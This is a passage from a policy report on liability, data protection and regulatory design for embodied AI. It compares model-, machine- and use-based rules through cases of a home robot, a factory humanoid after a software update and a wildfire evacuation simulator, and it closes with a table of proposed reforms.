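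The manufacturer could also argue in its defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. It should fail if a simple test with a dummy would have exposed the error, but it could succeed if the error arose from an unusual combination of lighting and posture that no known test would have found.

Perlo and colleagues worry that relying strictly on product liability could deter useful products, because manufacturers can't predict how courts will treat increasingly autonomous machines. This is a reasonable concern for a small company, but the directive's presumptions apply mainly where the company has the evidence and the injured person doesn't. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the uncertainty by keeping good logs.

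### When developer, integrator and operator differ

The directive covers manufacturers and some importers and sellers, but not a hospital that only uses a robot. If a porter switched off the speed limit, the patient's claim against the hospital would depend on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for common EU rules on such claims. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, so the patient could still argue that the robot was defective because its speed limit was too easy to switch off.

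A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified product. It is unclear when retraining counts as a substantial modification. An integrator that fine-tunes a robot's model on 50 recordings of hospital corridors makes a small change to the software, but that change might alter how the robot behaves near wheelchairs. The Mondaq article recommends that companies set criteria for substantial modification in advance and agree in their contracts on access to logs, update duties and liability.

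Liability can be hard to assign when different companies make a car and the software that helps drive it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating crashes involving openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to cars made by other companies. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles and that 11 other people were injured. NHTSA has not shown that the software was defective. Each party can argue that another is to blame, because the software developer did not build the brakes, the carmaker did not choose the software, and the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

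Some laws avoid this problem by naming a responsible party in advance, as the UK does with its authorised self-driving entity. According to Perlo and colleagues, German law makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car strictly liable for injuries. They object that this overlooks the manufacturer, the software updater and the operator. But it gives the victim one clear person to claim from, and the keeper's insurer can pursue the others afterwards, though it would still need the log to do so.

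The developer of a learned simulator is the hardest party to hold liable. Suppose it sold the robot's maker a simulator in which wet floors were as grippy as dry ones. The simulator is software, so it is a product, but it isn't part of the robot and probably doesn't count as a component. The patient would do better to sue the robot's maker, which would then have to rely on its contract with the developer to recover the money. If the contract doesn't promise accuracy on wet floors, the maker may have to bear the whole cost of an error it didn't introduce but could have found with one physical test.

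### The log is also a recording of people

The image that distinguishes a sensor fault from a model error shows a patient in a hospital corridor. In a home, the same log might show a child in the bath. Zhang and colleagues are more concerned about inference than about single images, because a system with enough spatial data can infer household routines, health problems and relationships that nobody disclosed. Deleting the video doesn't prevent this, since a list of times and positions can still show when a family sleeps and which room a visitor stayed in.

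In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever such data relate to an identifiable person. Perlo and colleagues write that it allows collection only for "legitimate interests", but this is just one of six possible legal grounds. Another is a legal obligation, which would cover the data that machinery law requires but not years of spare video. Whatever the ground, the company must:

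- collect data for a stated purpose and no more than it needs
- delete or anonymise them when it no longer needs them
- tell people about the recording and keep it secure
- assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high, as with large-scale monitoring of public places

The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so a robot's owner can usually film a dinner party without any formalities. The exemption does not cover the manufacturer that receives the video. The manufacturer has a contract with the owner, but the guests have not agreed to anything. Perlo and colleagues point out that a passer-by in a public place may not know who controls a robot's data or how to opt out. A robot could display a notice, but it would often film people before they could read it.

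Data protection law can also help injured people. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so the patient could request the accident footage without first persuading a court that the claim was plausible. The company may have to blur other people, and it can't hand over what it has already deleted.

The Mondaq article suggests processing images on the robot and reducing them to abstract data. This protects bystanders' privacy, but a log that contained only "path clear" could not show whether the camera or the model had failed. A better compromise is to keep raw images in a short loop that the robot continually overwrites, and save them only after a collision, a hard stop or a fall. A home robot that works for ten hours and saves three 30-second clips would keep 90 seconds, or 0.25 percent, of its footage.

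The loop has a serious weakness, because nothing prompts a robot to save images of a near miss with a toddler it didn't detect. A bumper or separate laser scanner could trigger some of these recordings, and a button could let people save the last minute. None of this would help with delayed harm, such as the glass of milk left on a tilted table.

Training data for simulators raise a similar conflict on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may not know which data they need until the simulator takes shape. They propose minimising data in stages, so that once a developer has validated its simulator, it keeps raw sensor data only for further validation and deletes the rest. Keeping validation data is sensible because a retrained simulator needs checking against the same measurements. But a developer that never declares its simulator finished could keep everything indefinitely,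 so the rule needs a deadline. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a good simulator can reduce the need to record real streets repeatedly.

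## Should rules attach to the model, the machine or the use?

Rules should attach mainly to the use, because the use determines who could get hurt and how badly. But hospitals, factories and cities often know little about the models inside the products they buy, so the machine's maker and the model's developer need duties of their own. The main reform proposals differ in how they divide these duties and how soon they would make them compulsory.

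A model rule applies when a company trains or releases a model. A machine rule applies when someone sells a physical product. A use rule applies when someone relies on a system for a particular purpose, such as moving patients or planning an evacuation, whatever the system consists of. The EU already has model rules for general-purpose AI, machine rules in its machinery law, and use rules in the AI Act's list of high-risk areas, such as employment.

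### Certification before deployment

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require embodied AI systems to pass safety evaluations before the public may use them. Each system would come with a model card, a short document that describes its training data, test results, safety measures and the settings it is designed for. Governments could then ban its use outside those settings and audit its maker. Perlo and colleagues leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies should run the tests.

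They begin their case by sorting 12 risks into four groups. For each risk, they judge how well US, UK and EU policy covers three related technologies: conventional robots, automated vehicles and AI agents that exist only as software.

| Group | Risks | Where the map shows a significant lack of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidents | Nowhere |
| Informational | Privacy violations; misinformation | Misinformation from automated vehicles |
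| Economic | Job losses; inequality; concentration of power | All three risks, for all three technologies |
| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of transparency; emotional attachment; transformation of society | The last two risks, for all three technologies |

Of the 36 combinations on the map, 16 have serious gaps, and 15 of those are economic or social. The map therefore supports certification less than one might expect, because a safety certificate can't replace lost wages or stop a lonely owner from falling in love with a robot. For those problems, Perlo and colleagues propose income support for displaced workers, research into emotional dependence, and possibly a ban on embodied AI in some areas of life.

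Still, partial coverage of three older technologies doesn't guarantee good coverage of embodied AI. A home humanoid has a robot's body and an agent's software, and it can go places that neither set of rules was written for. The ratings are also the authors' judgements from 2025, and some are out of date. For example, NHTSA has since withdrawn AV STEP, which they considered a promising framework to extend to other machines.

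Perlo and colleagues want tougher tests for an autonomous limousine than for a children's toy. The certificate would apply to the machine, but the setting would determine how hard it was to get, so the rule would partly regulate use too. They also mention a stricter option of allowing only systems quantifiably proven safe. This would currently exclude almost every general-purpose robot, because engineers can prove that a safety layer respects a speed limit but not that a learned model recognises a knife.

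### Safeguards that follow the deployment

Zhang and colleagues argue that safeguards must attach to the deployment context, because thresholds for each category of model are "easily gamed or outgrown". If a law required physics tests for simulators but not for renderers, a company could sell its scene generator as a renderer while its customers trained robots in it. Some recent models render, simulate and control a machine in a single network, so even an honest company would struggle to classify them.

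Under this approach, a company could judge a renderer for concept art by how convincing its output looks. A simulator for infrastructure planning would need correct geometry and physics, and a planner inside a robot would need repeated tests in varied real conditions. Oversight would continue after deployment, and incident reports would inform later versions of the standards.

Companies can also game rules based on use. A maker could label a humanoid robot "for research and demonstration only" and then sell it to the general public. Whatever the label says, a use rule therefore has to cover the product's foreseeable uses.

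Zhang and colleagues also call a rigid rulebook "premature and ill-conceived". They disclose that their institute receives funding from Nvidia and Google and that co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, and they say that no outside body determined their findings. Li's interest matters most for this recommendation, because rules that follow the deployment put most of the duties on the robot's maker or the hospital, and few on a company that only supplies world models. Her interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't weaken the renderer example.

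Whether rules are premature depends on the rule. There is no accepted method for measuring the accuracy of learned simulators, so a numerical limit in law would be arbitrary today. But rules on incident reports, logs and a buyer's right to test the vendor's simulator don't require such a method, and the brief supports all three. In the Stanford HAI interview, Amy Zegart says policymakers should first fund measurement at NIST, impose stricter conditions on public purchases and pay for shared datasets. Of these steps, only the purchasing conditions would oblige a company to do anything, and only if it sells to the government, which the maker of a home robot may never do.

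### Reporting where robots work

Liu (2026) prioritizes the state's ability to observe and respond in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that deployment may outpace public institutions in three ways. Governments may be slow to see where robots work and what they change (observational lag), to act on what they see (institutional lag), and to help the people who lose out (distributive lag).

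Liu considers a lag over only when there is a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or funded support. Consultations don't count. By that standard, China's proposed humanoid standards have not ended its institutional lag, and neither has the EU's commitment to write AI requirements for machinery.

The paper is mainly about jobs. Employment statistics show whether people have work but not which tasks they do, so a warehouse could switch all its internal transport to robots without any change in the official figures. Several of Liu's remedies, such as retraining and automatic adjustment funds, would not prevent injuries.

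Liu's proposal would, however. It would have large deployers, integrators and platform operators in the most affected sectors file regular reports listing each system's model version, provider, integrator, site, tasks and operating hours. Liu's example for warehouses also includes safety incidents. In the earlier example, where ten factories each record one broken wrist, the combined reports could show that all ten robots ran version 4.2 of the same model. If that version had worked for 50,000 hours in total, while version 4.1 had caused one injury in 200,000 hours, the injury rate would have risen 40-fold. That would give a regulator good reason to ask for a return to version 4.1.

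Liu's suggested triggers for an official review are not based on injuries. In the warehouse example, a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent, or if one platform controls over half of a region's automated capacity. Liu describes these numbers as illustrative. A safety regulator would need a trigger based on injuries per operating hour.

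The claim that deployment is moving faster than governments is also hard to test. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many run on general-purpose models. Liu acknowledges that there is little direct data on such robots. That is a good reason to collect reports, but it only weakly supports setting up adjustment funds now.

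### The case for relying on existing law

VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association, comes closest to saying that current law is enough. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, it says machine safety is "already strictly regulated – including the use of AI". A robot that crushes someone's hand is unsafe whether its movement was programmed by a person or generated by a neural network, and machinery law, employers' duties and product liability already apply. BDI, the federation of German industries, complains that regulators too often treat industrial AI like a generic consumer application. It wants AI in robots to stay under product-safety law, without a second testing regime.

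A second regime could be expensive. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in extra compliance costs for one high-risk AI product. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, puts the duplicated costs for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. Such costs hit small companies hardest. At the Commission's upper figure, a start-up that sold 20 robots would pay nearly €16,000 per robot, while a manufacturer that sold 10,000 would pay about €32.

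Delay can also lead to deaths. Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer, Jason Fiorillo, told a congressional subcommittee that the company's robots investigate suspected bombs and enter potentially toxic spaces (Fiorillo (2026), in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*). While such a robot waits for approval, a person may have to do its work. Fiorillo adds that data from real deployments are the most useful for improving robots, so slow approval could also slow their improvement. This is a serious argument, but it supports small supervised pilots at least as well as unrestricted sales.

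The cost estimates come from organisations that wanted the rules changed. According to one of them, ZVEI, the Commission expects the extra cost to fall to between €23,850 and €40,400 if a company can use procedures it already has, such as its risk-management system. Sharing procedures between the two sets of rules would therefore remove about 90 percent of the extra cost without removing the AI requirements.

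Most of the industry groups don't claim that existing law is enough. In a paper on where the AI Act should place regulated products, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) says it is not asking for deregulation and wants AI requirements to form part of each sector's law. Fiorillo asks Congress for a new national risk-based framework that would override state rules on safety standards, testing and commercial deployment. The American trade association A3 wants modernised standards for AI-powered robots, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 presents national robotics strategy to U.S. Congress*. Their disagreement with critics is mostly about who should write the rules and how many times a company should have to prove the same thing.

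The prediction that rules will slow useful robots is still untested. In *Proposed new European laws will cause ‘severe damage’ to industry*, Allinson (2021) reported a joint warning from robotics associations about the AI Act and the new machinery law. One of their leaders said that mandatory third-party certification would discourage companies from using AI. Five years later, neither law's main requirements for robots have taken effect.

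Perlo and colleagues consider another reason to hold back, which is that customers might reward safe products the way Apple's customers reward privacy. Fiorillo's testimony suggests otherwise. He says research laboratories used to buy mostly Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots but switched to Chinese ones that were cheaper, less reliable and less safe, because they were good enough. He is describing his competitors, so his view of their safety needs independent confirmation. If he is right, though, even expert buyers don't pay much for safety.

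Existing law works best for hazards that an assessor can measure before sale, such as speed, force and braking distance. It works less well for products that span legal categories. An opinion article in Fair Observer points out that a delivery robot, a warehouse machine and a care robot may fall under different rules even though they raise similar questions about safety and control. The argument for relying on machinery law also doesn't apply to systems that aren't machines.

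### Testing the three approaches

The next three cases assume a well-designed version of each rule. The model rule requires the developer to test for physical hazards and give the results to any company that licenses the model. The machine rule requires an outside assessment before sale. The use rule requires whoever relies on the system to show that it is safe enough for the setting where they use it.

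#### A home robot

A robot tidies a bathroom and moves a grandmother's heart pills from a high shelf to a low drawer, where a toddler finds them the next morning. The robot never moved fast, pressed hard or came near the child.

The model rule is the most likely to prevent this. A developer can test whether its model recognises medicines and keeps them out of children's reach, and one correction would improve every brand of robot that uses the model. But the developer can't test the model in every robot body (the problem of embodiment gain), so it could easily miss a battery that catches fire or a knee that gives way on the stairs. An assessor under the machine rule would look for both, but couldn't test the robot with every object it might find in a home.

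The use rule is weakest here because the user is a family. Parents can't evaluate a neural network, and no inspector will check how they use the robot at home. The closest substitute is Perlo and colleagues' idea of limiting a robot to the settings its maker has tested, which in practice would be a machine rule that specifies permitted uses. For example, the maker could block the robot from handling medicines until it had evidence that this was safe.

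#### A factory humanoid updated overnight

The humanoid from the earlier stopping-distance example carries boxes around a factory. It takes two seconds to crouch and must react at 4.5 metres. An outside assessor has approved it, and the maker has set its trigger at 5 metres to be safe.

On Monday night, the maker installs a new balance policy. The robot now falls less often but needs three seconds to crouch. By the same safety-distance formula, it has to react when a person is 6.6 metres away, but its trigger is still set at 5 metres. On Tuesday morning, someone could reach the robot before it is safely down, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

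An assessment that ends when the robot is sold would not cover the change. The model rule would cover it only if it applied to small updates, and the developer might not know how close people walk to robots in this factory. The use rule makes the employer responsible. Anyone with a stopwatch could find the problem on Tuesday morning, but the employer would first have to know that the maker had changed how the robot balances.

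Requiring a new certificate for every update would delay fixes. If an assessment took three months and the maker released an update every month, the factory would always run old software, including any faults that newer versions had fixed. It would be better for the machine rule to keep applying after sale. The maker would measure how long the robot takes to crouch with each new version, tell the employer what had changed, try the update on a few robots first and keep the old version ready.

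Grab, which is piloting delivery robots in Singapore, told a conference that it tests in simulation and with a few robots before expanding to hundreds, then monitors them. MLex (2026) reports that discussions at the same conference favoured continuous testing and monitoring over one-time certification alone. China has announced rules on remote updates for automated vehicles because, as Perlo and colleagues explain, an update can contain bugs or conceal a defect.

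#### A city evacuation simulator

Zhang and colleagues open their brief with an official who has to decide at 2 a.m. which roads people can use to escape a wildfire. Suppose the official uses a learned simulator to estimate how long 3,000 cars will need to leave town on one road. The simulator, trained on ordinary rush hours, predicts 1,500 cars an hour, so everyone should be out in two hours. The fire should reach the road in two and a half hours, so the official approves the plan. But in thick smoke the road carries only 900 cars an hour, and 750 cars are still on it when the fire arrives.

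The machine rule doesn't apply, because the simulator has no body. A model rule that depends on compute or generality probably wouldn't cover it either, since the European Commission gives a specialised model of weather or physical systems as an example of a model that isn't general-purpose. A better model rule could require the developer to disclose that the training data contained few fires, but the developer wouldn't know this town's roads.

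The use rule fits much better. It applies because lives depend on the prediction, however small the model. Before the fire season, the city would have to compare the simulator's predictions with records of past evacuations, because starting at 2 a.m. would be too late.

A rule attached to a use depends on how legislators describe that use. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services and safety components in the management of road traffic, and a lawyer could argue that advice on evacuation routes is neither. Uses also change. A city might buy a simulator to plan bus lanes, and someone might use it during a fire because nothing else is available.

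Rules on use also do little to stop people who intend harm. A simulator that shows which road closure would trap the most cars is useful to both a planner and an attacker, and the attacker will ignore any requirement to file an assessment. Only controls on who can obtain the model could stop such an attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) warns that policymakers have barely begun to anticipate the security implications of world models.

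| | Model rule | Machine rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home robot** | Can catch poor judgement about pills. Misses faults in the body. | Catches fires, falls and trapped fingers. May miss the pills. | Misses most hazards, because a family can't assess the robot. |
| **Factory humanoid after an update** | Misses small updates and the factory's layout. | Misses the change unless the maker's duties continue after sale. | Catches the change if the employer knows about it. |
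| **Evacuation simulator** | Can reveal gaps in training data and limit who gets access. Misses local conditions. | Doesn't apply. | Catches the error if the law covers this use and the city tests in advance. |

Liu's principle that responsibility must follow control suits all three cases. The developer controls the training data and the model's judgement, the maker controls the body and the updates, and the factory or city controls the setting. In a home, the maker has to take on most of the user's responsibility because the family can't. The amount of evidence each party needs would then depend on the use.

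### Specific changes, by addressee

Some of these proposals name the body that should act. Where a proposal mentions only governments or national bodies in general, the table lists it under sector regulators, who would probably have to carry it out.

| Addressee | What the change would require | Who proposes it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Adopt AI requirements for machinery, including rules on data, logs and human oversight | EU legislators have made this compulsory. The European Trade Union Confederation wants it done well before August 2028. | No other AI requirements take over if the Commission is late. |
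| European Commission | Clarify whether the duty to be able to correct a machine "at all times" means live control, remote updates or something else | Perlo and colleagues ask for clarification without naming the Commission. | One answer has to suit both a fixed arm and a walking humanoid. |
| NIST | Develop shared methods for evaluating world models | Zhang and colleagues | The science is immature, and NIST can't force companies to use its methods. |
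| Sector regulators | Define operating conditions and reporting requirements for their own sectors | Zhang and colleagues | Many have few staff who can evaluate learned models. |
| Sector regulators | Certify embodied AI before deployment, with tougher tests for riskier uses | Perlo and colleagues | No current test reliably predicts a general-purpose robot's failure rate, and updates can outdate a certificate. |
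| Sector regulators | Collect regular reports on model versions, sites, tasks and operating hours | Liu | Companies may manipulate the figures or object to revealing commercial secrets. |
| ISO and IEC | Require a "black box" that stores sensor data, and the robot's reasoning if possible, from the minutes before an accident | Perlo and colleagues | The box also records bystanders and gives hackers another target. |
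| ISO and IEC | Modernise standards for AI-powered robots | A3, which addresses the industry in general | Experts have to agree on requirements while designs are still changing. |
| Public buyers | Make independent testing, access to the vendor's simulator and real-world validation standard conditions of purchase | Amy Zegart, in the Stanford HAI interview | Vendors protect trade secrets, and few buyers have the expertise to question the results. |
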